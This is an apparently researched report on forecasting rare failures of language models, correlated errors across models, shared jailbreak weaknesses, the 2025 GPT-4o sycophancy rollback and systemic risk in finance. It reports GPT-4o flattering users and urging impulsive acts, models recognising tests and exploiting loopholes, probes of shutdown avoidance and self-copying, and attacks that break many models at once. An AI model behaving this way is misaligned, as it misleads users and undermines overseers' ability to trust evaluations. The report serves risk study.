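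For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write 100,000 prompts for each question, and then calculated how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two underlying base models were to reply with one specific harmful sentence. They could then compare a forecast based on a few hundred prompts with the results from tens of thousands of others.

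When the Gumbel-tail method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes tested, its average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and ignores the special behaviour of the highest ones, was off by a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. The lower rate of underestimates is probably the most useful result, since a developer who gets an underestimate may release a model that should have stayed in testing.

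The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions describing its job. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent.

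The forecasts reach at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment takes six. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In practice, attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on past conversations, but those won't include uses that emerge later.

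### When the straight line fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, the deployment set was only about eight times the size of the test set, but the forecast was still too low by a factor of about 60. Both sets came from a random split of the same prompts, so a change in how people used the models can't explain the error.

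They explain that a test can come from the right distribution and still lack a rare kind of input. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test would then come from ordinary prompts, and extending the line through them would not predict how the model responds to the rare ones. The line may also bend upwards beyond the range of the test, which would make the extrapolation fail too.

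This may be why the two studies differ on the direction of the error. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a question from one set of instructions, so the prompts were probably fairly similar, while real users write about many different subjects. If this explanation is right, the 34% figure is too optimistic for a public chatbot.

Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that two distributions of queries can look almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. So even if a developer shows that a test is representative on average, it may not be representative of the extremes.

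One proposal is to train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it, and a few of the attacks were much stronger than the rest. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But this worked only with a safeguard. In a run without one, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, because a model that fails badly can be as predictable as one that rarely fails. The models trained this way had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the technique would work on the largest systems.

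Angell and colleagues studied the other half of the problem, the randomness of the answers. They gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, and repeated each request 10,000 times per model. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
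|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model may well get the same question 10,000 times, almost always from different people. Some of the increase in harmful answers could be due to the judge, whose rare errors also accumulate over many answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests if it checked 10,000 harmless answers to each.

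Sampling at this rate takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, then count each harmful answer, weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighting corrects for the alteration. The resulting estimates match brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have for commercial systems.

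Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully was about 5 in a trillion when the question was about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the question instead asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand. The first estimate is not very reliable because it is so small, and the second is the highest among 25 rewordings. Still, neither wording is a clever attack, and a test that included only the first would have missed the problem.

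Methods are improving quickly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the altered model by repeatedly shifting sampling effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion, with an adjustable extra penalty for underestimates. These tools make it easier to measure failures that a tester has thought to look for.

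### What happened with ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and missed a failure that it could have found in a small test. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts ChatGPT's active users at 500 million.

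OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic update. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes probably weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

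People in the trial used the flattering model, and OpenAI counted their approval in the model's favour, so this was not a rare fault that a small sample had missed. A trial with ten times as many users would probably have given the same misleading result with more confidence. The forecasting methods would not have helped either, because they need someone to define the unwanted behaviour first.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about another day. The model's flattery reached a huge number of people within days. OpenAI could withdraw the faulty version almost as fast, but any effect it had on people's decisions in the meantime was harder to undo.

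Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 800 million weekly users at the time, the Australian Psychological Society calculated that the first group comes to 560,000 people a week and the second to 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

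The estimates are rough. OpenAI points out that a test for something rare can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For instance, if 0.07% of users were in crisis and the detector found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, about half of the people it flagged would not be in crisis. Clinicians who judged the model's responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

More importantly, these figures count people in distress. They don't count people whom ChatGPT harmed. Any service with 800 million users has many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will mention it. To get from signs to harm, one needs two more numbers:

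$$\text{people harmed per week}=N\times s\times f\times h$$

$N$ is the number of users, $s$ the share who show signs of a crisis, $f$ the share of those who get a bad response, and $h$ the chance that the response causes serious harm that would not have happened otherwise. OpenAI published an estimate of $s$, but for $f$ it mainly gave a relative improvement, an estimated 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also reported that the new model behaved as desired in 91% of difficult test conversations on these subjects, up from 77%, but it chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of $h$.

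The result depends almost entirely on the missing numbers. Among the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, ChatGPT would seriously harm 120 a week if $f$ and $h$ were both 1%, but only about one if both were 0.1%. The formula also leaves out anyone the model persuaded to call a crisis line, so the net effect could be positive.

The Australian Psychological Society mentions a lawsuit in which the family of an American high-school student alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. A ruling for the family would establish that such harm happens but provide little evidence of how often. Finding the rate would require comparing chatbot users with similar people who didn't use one, or who used one that responded differently.

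### How far scale can take a small harm

Suppose that one request in a billion (another invented rate) leads to a death that would not have happened otherwise, and that people make two billion requests a day. About 730 people would die each year. That would be a scandal, and the total would count as a large accident. But about two people would die each day, in different places and for different reasons. If the deaths were independent, the chance of fifty on the same day would be less than one in $10^{50}$. They would never meet California's single-incident threshold.

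A model that handles two billion requests a day would need to cause about one death per 730,000 requests to kill a million people a year in this way. That is more than 2,700 deaths a day, and someone would very likely notice and switch the model off. Harm of this kind grows only in proportion to use, so ten times as many requests lead to ten times as many injuries, but the individual injuries are no worse.

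How much scale worsens the worst failure depends on how widely failures vary in severity. If the chance that a failure is worse than severity $x$ falls exponentially with $x$, the worst of $N$ failures grows only as $\log N$, so even a vast number of requests adds little to it. If that chance instead falls as a power, $x^{-\alpha}$, the worst failure grows as $N^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, ten times as many failures make the worst one ten times as bad. Bad medical advice to one person belongs in the first group, since it rarely harms more than one patient. An answer that supplies a missing step to someone trying to start a pandemic may belong in the second. Scale can also become much more dangerous if failures aren't independent, as when thousands of people get the same wrong answer on the same day.

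## How shared models make failures happen together

When many people depend on one model, a single cause can produce many failures at once. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times a day on average, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million fault. If the failures are independent, nearly every day will have about 1,000. If they all come from one hidden fault that appears on one day in 1,000, nothing goes wrong for years, and then a million requests fail in a day. The average is the same, but hospitals and banks would find a million failures at once much harder to absorb.

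In a monoculture, many users rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. It is unclear how much LLMs differ in practice, because models from rival companies may have learned to make the same mistakes.

### The cost of sharing the best tool

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presents the first formal model of algorithmic monoculture and shows that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking. The firms pick in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

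Under fairly natural conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had kept their less accurate evaluators. If the shared ranking underrates an excellent candidate, both firms pass that person over, whereas separate evaluators would give the candidate two chances. This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic because each driver sensibly chooses to use it.

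The loss from sharing can be small. In an example with three candidates, the hires were about 4% worse. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire fell from 0.552 to 0.551. For some patterns of error in the rankings, sharing does no harm or even helps.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the damage is limited. However many firms and sources of advice there are, the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice as much as the set the firms get when each acts in its own interest. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.)

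The proof compares the selfish outcome with the best one. Suppose candidates whom other firms have already taken account for at least half the value of the best outcome. The selfish outcome includes those candidates, so it is worth at least half as much as the best one. Otherwise, more than half of that value lies in candidates who were still available. Firms could have hired them, or people at least as good on average, by switching to the advice they use in the best outcome. Since no firm gains by switching, the selfish outcome must again be worth at least half as much as the best one.

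The limit holds only if each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. When rankings violate this condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. That case matters more for catastrophic risk, because the concern is that a widely used model might become systematically wrong about something.

Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves the same number of people unemployed as separate algorithms would. Human recruiters also share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates. And one algorithm can combine many independent assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate did best, separate algorithms were a close second, and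 an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that combining estimates this way may cost too much in practice.

The argument about jobs doesn't apply to most dangerous uses. When an algorithm wrongly rejects one applicant, somebody else gets the job, but when a model recommends the wrong dose to one patient, no other patient benefits. The point about human bias still applies, because doctors who read the same textbooks make some of the same mistakes. A shared model should therefore be compared with real people, whose errors are partly shared.

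### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies helps avoid monoculture only if the models fail on different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Good models often agree because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

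When two models on a Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. That leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

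Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Even unrelated models could give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because exam writers deliberately include tempting wrong answers. Two unrelated students might also pick the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the matches don't prove that common training caused the mistakes. But the cause matters little to someone relying on two models to catch each other's errors, because a shared mistake can go unnoticed either way.

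Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much they would agree if they were independent but just as accurate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement of 85% would mean very little. A $\kappa$ of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option, including the ones it doesn't choose.

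They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes on both question sets. Harder questions seemed to explain little of the trend, and its cause remains unclear. Both studies used multiple-choice tests on models from 2025 or earlier, so they provide only indirect evidence about current agents doing long tasks.

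### Checkers that share blind spots

Similar mistakes weaken a common safeguard, in which one model checks another's work. Suppose that each of two models misses a particular kind of fault with probability $p$, and that their misses have correlation $\rho$. The chance that both miss it is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 1% and the models are independent, a fault gets past both about once in 10,000 times. With a correlation of 0.5, it gets past both about once in 200 times. The second check still halves the number of missed faults, but a safety engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the rate of missed faults by a factor of about 50.

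An AI judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that, even after adjusting for the models' actual accuracy, all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

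Accuracy matters as well as diversity. Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which firms used LLMs to assess real résumés. When 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they rated highest, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, even if each firm chose its model at random. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a fuller version of the simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, firms made their best hires with the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. Among the LLM markets, results were worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model.

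### Errors that don't average out

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard piece of statistics to show what happens when many similar models act at once. Suppose $N$ models each make an error that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, a measure of how widely it spreads. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. The variance of their average error contains $N$ individual variances and $N(N-1)$ terms for the pairs:

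$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Bigl[N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\Bigr]=\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

Adding more models shrinks the first term on the right towards zero but doesn't change $\rho\sigma^2$, the part of the error that the models share.

Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, so $\rho$ is about 0.48. Put into the formula, these figures give:

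| Number of models | Variance at this correlation | Variance if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.000021 |

The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance. With 1,000 models it is about 0.10, roughly 22 times the 0.005 it would be if they were independent. Averaging even an unlimited number of these models would reduce the error only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

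The estimates come from an experiment in which seven LLMs acted as traders in 64 invented situations. The situations varied in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility, and analysts' opinions. For each model, the researchers measured how strongly its trades responded to the gap, then examined the part of its trading that this response didn't explain. Calling this remainder an "error" is a simplification, since some of it could be a reasonable response to the news.

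Across all 21 pairs of models, the remainders were more strongly correlated when the models were more capable, by either of two general measures of ability. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. Their list has two models from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. Kim and colleagues had more than 60,000 pairs from the Hugging Face leaderboard and found that a common developer did matter. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they aren't 21 independent pieces of evidence, and the models were mostly small and cheap. The formula is solid, but the value of $\rho$ for today's best models could be quite different. The researchers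 also checked the curve only with groups of two to eight drawn from their seven models, not with 1,000 models.

### When agreement helps

Nothing in the formula makes correlation bad in itself, and agreement is useful when models agree because they are all correct. The second experiment by Ross and colleagues illustrates this with a simulated market in a single share, whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were LLMs, which were given the price, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. The others were "noise traders", simple programs that bought and sold at random.

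As LLMs replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. This happened with all three models tested, each in its own market, with five runs per condition. When every trader was an LLM, the average gap between price and value ranged from 1.33 to 2.10, depending on how aggressively the model traded on a gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded the most cautiously and left the largest gap, although it was the most capable of the three.

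Unsurprisingly, traders with an estimate of the right price beat traders who act at random. A harder test would compare a market of identical LLMs with a market of equally able traders who think differently from one another. Still, the result shows that adding LLMs doesn't always make a market less stable.

In the third experiment, every LLM trader also received eight comments about the market in each round. In one version, the comments were mixed and generic. In the other, every comment contained a false claim that the displayed estimate overstated the share's true value by 25% to 30%, and an instruction to use a lower figure.

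With only LLMs in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders, who can't read commentary and so can't be misled by it. Under the mixed commentary, every order had pushed the price in the right direction. Under the false commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Claude Haiku's and only 42% of Claude Sonnet's, which is slightly worse than chance.

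The set-up was harsh because every trader received the same lie in every round and nobody had better information. There were also only three runs per condition. People who believed the commentary would probably have done badly too. Real markets also contain investors who look for mistaken crowds to bet against. The experiment shows how a stabilising influence can become a destabilising one, but not how often this would happen outside a simulation.

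Models can fail together because they have something in common, such as training data, or because they are reading the same false information. Mixing different families of model can reduce the first kind of failure but may not help much with the second. If a false report reaches every trader, hospital or newsroom on the same morning, five different models would all start from that report. Separate sources of information, or a person who checks the report before anyone acts on it, would give better protection.

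### One attack, many models

An attacker can also exploit weaknesses that models share. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and the new model may pick up weaknesses along with abilities. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure shared weakness by counting how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. An attack here is an altered request that gets a harmful answer. For eight models, the count ranges from one, if a single attack works on all of them, to eight, if each model needs its own.

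Finding the smallest set of attacks exactly is too hard, so they used a step-by-step search. It looks for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats on the rest. They ran the search on groups of open models before and after training them on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on outputs from Claude.

| Group | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After further training on Claude |
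|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 attacks | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.3 attacks | 3.1 | 1.7 |

These figures are averages over many harmful requests. In the six-model group, the number of attacks fell by almost half. Neither teacher was consistently worse, since the larger group lost most of its diversity in the first round of training and the smaller group in the second.

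Part of the decline may come from extra training weakening the models' refusals, since a model that answers the plain request counts as broken without any attack. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the two effects in another group, of ten very small models, the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%. This suggests that the models came to share more weaknesses, though training each model on a different teacher would be a cleaner test.

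The attacks also relied on full access to the models' weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial systems. Attackers have that access permanently when a model's weights are open, and a repair reaches only the people who choose to install it. A company that runs its own model can fix a known weakness for every user at once, so a shared weakness can be easier to fix than many separate ones.

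### Single points of failure

The clearest kind of shared failure can happen even if rival models are nothing alike, because many products already run on one company's model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a problem with one widely used model could cause failures across finance, healthcare and other critical sectors, and noted that little research existed on predicting or preventing this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. If that happened with a widely used model, every product built on it could be affected.

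*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 80% of the market. The report is about insurance, and Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks. But insurers have long experience with the underlying problem. They call it accumulation risk, the risk that one event will lead many customers to claim at the same time.

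An invented example shows why shared failures worry insurers. An insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss, so it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it would pay more than about $190 million only once in roughly 250 years. But if all the losses come from one fault in a model that every customer uses, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the $10 billion payout would bankrupt an insurer that had prepared for $190 million.

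Competition between providers can make the largest losses less likely. If three providers each serve a third of the customers and fail independently, one failure costs about $3.3 billion instead of $10 billion, though failures happen about three times as often. This benefit shrinks to the extent that the three make the same mistakes, because they can then fail together and cause the full $10 billion loss.

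Insurers estimate such losses for hurricanes by describing a possible storm, identifying the insured buildings in its path, and adding up the estimated damage to each, rather than just averaging past claims. They repeat this for many storms to find the loss they should expect once in 100 or 250 years. Trout and colleagues want insurers to do the same for AI, starting with events such as a faulty update at a major provider. This is difficult because nobody systematically tracks which companies' agents depend on which models, cloud services and tools. Many older policies also cover AI losses without mentioning them, so an insurer may not know how much it has promised to pay.

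For now, insurers exclude large failures at AI providers and limit cover to tens of millions of dollars. They do this because they can't yet price the risk, which doesn't imply that they think a disaster is likely. Their customers would bear most of the loss from such a failure.

### Backups, versions and patches

Trout and colleagues also give several reasons why a shared failure might stay small. Each provider offers several kinds of model, which fail in different ways. Most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. Companies replace or repair models so often that a weakness may not last long enough for anyone to exploit it widely. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could in principle affect almost every model, but none has persisted or caused a major loss.

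Backups work best during an outage, which software can easily detect and respond to by switching providers within seconds. They are less useful when a model keeps giving confident wrong answers, because the software has no signal to switch. A company could run two models all the time and have a person step in whenever they disagree. Even on HELM, two models that were both wrong gave different answers about 40% of the time, so this check would catch many errors that a single model would miss. Running two models also costs more, and the most serious mistakes might be among those that both models make.

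Fast repairs limit how long a fault lasts, but someone has to notice the fault first. OpenAI took about four days to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, even though users were complaining publicly. A subtle error in medical advice or computer code could take much longer to find. The channels that deliver repairs can also spread new faults quickly, as happened with a faulty CrowdStrike security update in 2024.

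The absence of a major loss so far is some evidence that the risk is low, but less than it seems. In the insurance example with one shared model, there is about a 90% chance of going ten years without a $10 billion loss, even though one is possible in any year. LLMs have been in wide use for only about four years, and for most of that time people read their answers before acting on them. A company that withdraws a faulty model can prevent further wrong answers, but it can't cancel a payment that has already gone through or restore power to a hospital that has lost it.

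## What can go wrong when models are built into critical systems

When a company builds a model into a payment system or a warehouse, the damage from a wrong answer depends as much on the surrounding system as on the model. People were studying how such systems fail long before LLMs existed, and the best-known account is by the sociologist Charles Perrow.

### Normal accidents

Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began when a minor fault stopped the pumps supplying water to the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room was designed to go out when the valve received a command to close, whether or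 not it actually closed. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. Other instruments seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

Perrow thought that complex interactions and tight coupling made such accidents possible. Interactions are complex when parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers didn't plan and its operators can't see. Coupling is tight when steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so confusion there can last for months without hurting anyone, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident however careful its staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because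 they result from the system's structure, not because they are frequent.

The obvious remedies conflict with each other. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that decentralising control loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. A new safety device also adds a part that can interact with the others.

Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen or how bad they will be. It is also hard to test, because a plant with a perfect record may not have had its accident yet. Perrow didn't apply the theory to every disaster. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that he blamed Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on serious failures of management. Other researchers have studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft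 carriers, which do dangerous and complicated work with very few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that people and AI in high-risk work must together meet that standard.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes Maas's argument that even narrow AI is prone to what Perrow called normal accidents, because it is opaque, it interacts quickly, and its developers have goals besides safety and are racing one another. The argument rests mostly on AI's resemblance to other systems that have such accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably insists that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system should explain which parts would interact, and how.

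### From suggestion to shortage

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an LLM to order medicines. At first the model reads the stock records and suggests orders, and a pharmacist approves each one. Checking 2,000 orders a day at 30 seconds each takes nearly 17 hours of work. The suggestions are almost always right, so managers let the model place routine orders itself. If one order in 1,000 is wrong and a pharmacist would have caught 90% of the errors, this change raises uncaught errors from one every five days to two a day. Most of them do no harm, so the old checks seem unnecessary.

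Over the next few years, the fallback weakens. The pharmacists who used to order by hand leave, and the list of emergency suppliers goes out of date. Because deliveries have been reliable, the hospitals cut their spare stock from a month's supply to a week's, which saves money but leaves them less time to respond if deliveries fail.

Suppose a hospital's supplier starts selling insulin in single vials instead of boxes of ten, under the same product code. The hospital's ordering model keeps ordering the same number and gets a tenth as much. A forecasting program treats the smaller deliveries as lower demand and reduces the next order. The supplier's own agent responds to the reduced order by sending the spare insulin to other customers. Every screen wrongly shows low demand, much as an indicator light at Three Mile Island suggested that an open valve was closed. Each program has done roughly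 what its makers intended with the information it received, and the staff discover the problem when the wards run short.

An ordinary ordering program could make the same mistake. But ordinary programs need structured inputs, so people still handle the emails, exceptions and vague instructions. An LLM can handle those too, which lets companies automate steps where a person used to notice when something looked odd.

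### A crash in minutes and an outage in days

Two failures of older automated systems give an idea of the size such accidents can reach and how people recover from them.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, with the Dow Jones index briefly down about 9%. In a joint report, the two US market regulators traced much of the crash to a fund manager's program for selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means that a market can absorb more sales, but that afternoon it was high because fast automated traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The extra volume made the program sell faster,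 which pushed the price down further.

The worst of the fall in the futures market ended when the exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to rise. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Researchers still disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the fall. US prosecutors later charged a British trader whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure.

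The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was simpler but took much longer to repair. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it sent customers an update that needed 21 pieces of data when the software supplied only 20. Computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing piece, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

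CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but the computers it had disabled couldn't start, so they couldn't download a repair. Technicians had to visit many of the machines and delete the file by hand, and it took over a week to get nearly all of them working again. The stock market recovered faster because the exchanges were still running and had complete records. By the definitions used here, CrowdStrike's outage was a large accident in financial terms.

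### Finance

Most automated systems in finance aren't LLMs. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms used some form of AI, but foundation models, which include LLMs, made up only 17% of the uses. About 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. The top three outside model providers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate current use.

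In April 2025 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee set out how AI could threaten the whole financial system. Firms that use similar models might take similar positions and then all sell at once, as the LLM traders misled by false commentary did in simulation. Many firms might also lose an essential service if one AI provider failed. A trading model might even learn to make market stress more likely because stress is profitable, though nobody intended it to. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the major economies, was concerned that authorities lacked good data on which firms relied on which AI providers, and for what. In January 2026 a committee of the British Parliament urged the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed around AI.

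So regulators have described plausible ways for things to go wrong, but they haven't measured how likely any of them is. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, try to provide a mathematical theory. They work at the US Federal Reserve, though the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. Their starting point is the formula that banks use for expected losses on loans, which they adapt to agents:

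$$\text{expected harm}=p\times s\times b$$

The expected harm is $p \times s \times b$, where $p$ is the probability of a harmful action, $s$ is the severity of the harm, and $b$ is the "blast radius", or how much the action can reach. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making a bad payment, a bad payment loses 60% of the money involved, and the agent can move $50 million. The expected loss is $3,000 a day. If the agent's owner raises the limit to $500 million, the expected loss rises to $30,000 a day, although the model is the same. Developers publish model tests that are relevant to $p$, but $b$ depends on permissions that each customer sets.

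Nagaraj and Lee apply the same arithmetic to irreversible harm as to rare model failures. If irreversible events happen at a constant rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 9.5%. Halving the rate reduces that chance to about 4.9%. Monitoring that notices an event only after it has happened doesn't lower the rate, so the chance stays the same. They conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and they recommend limiting how much the financial system depends on any one model.

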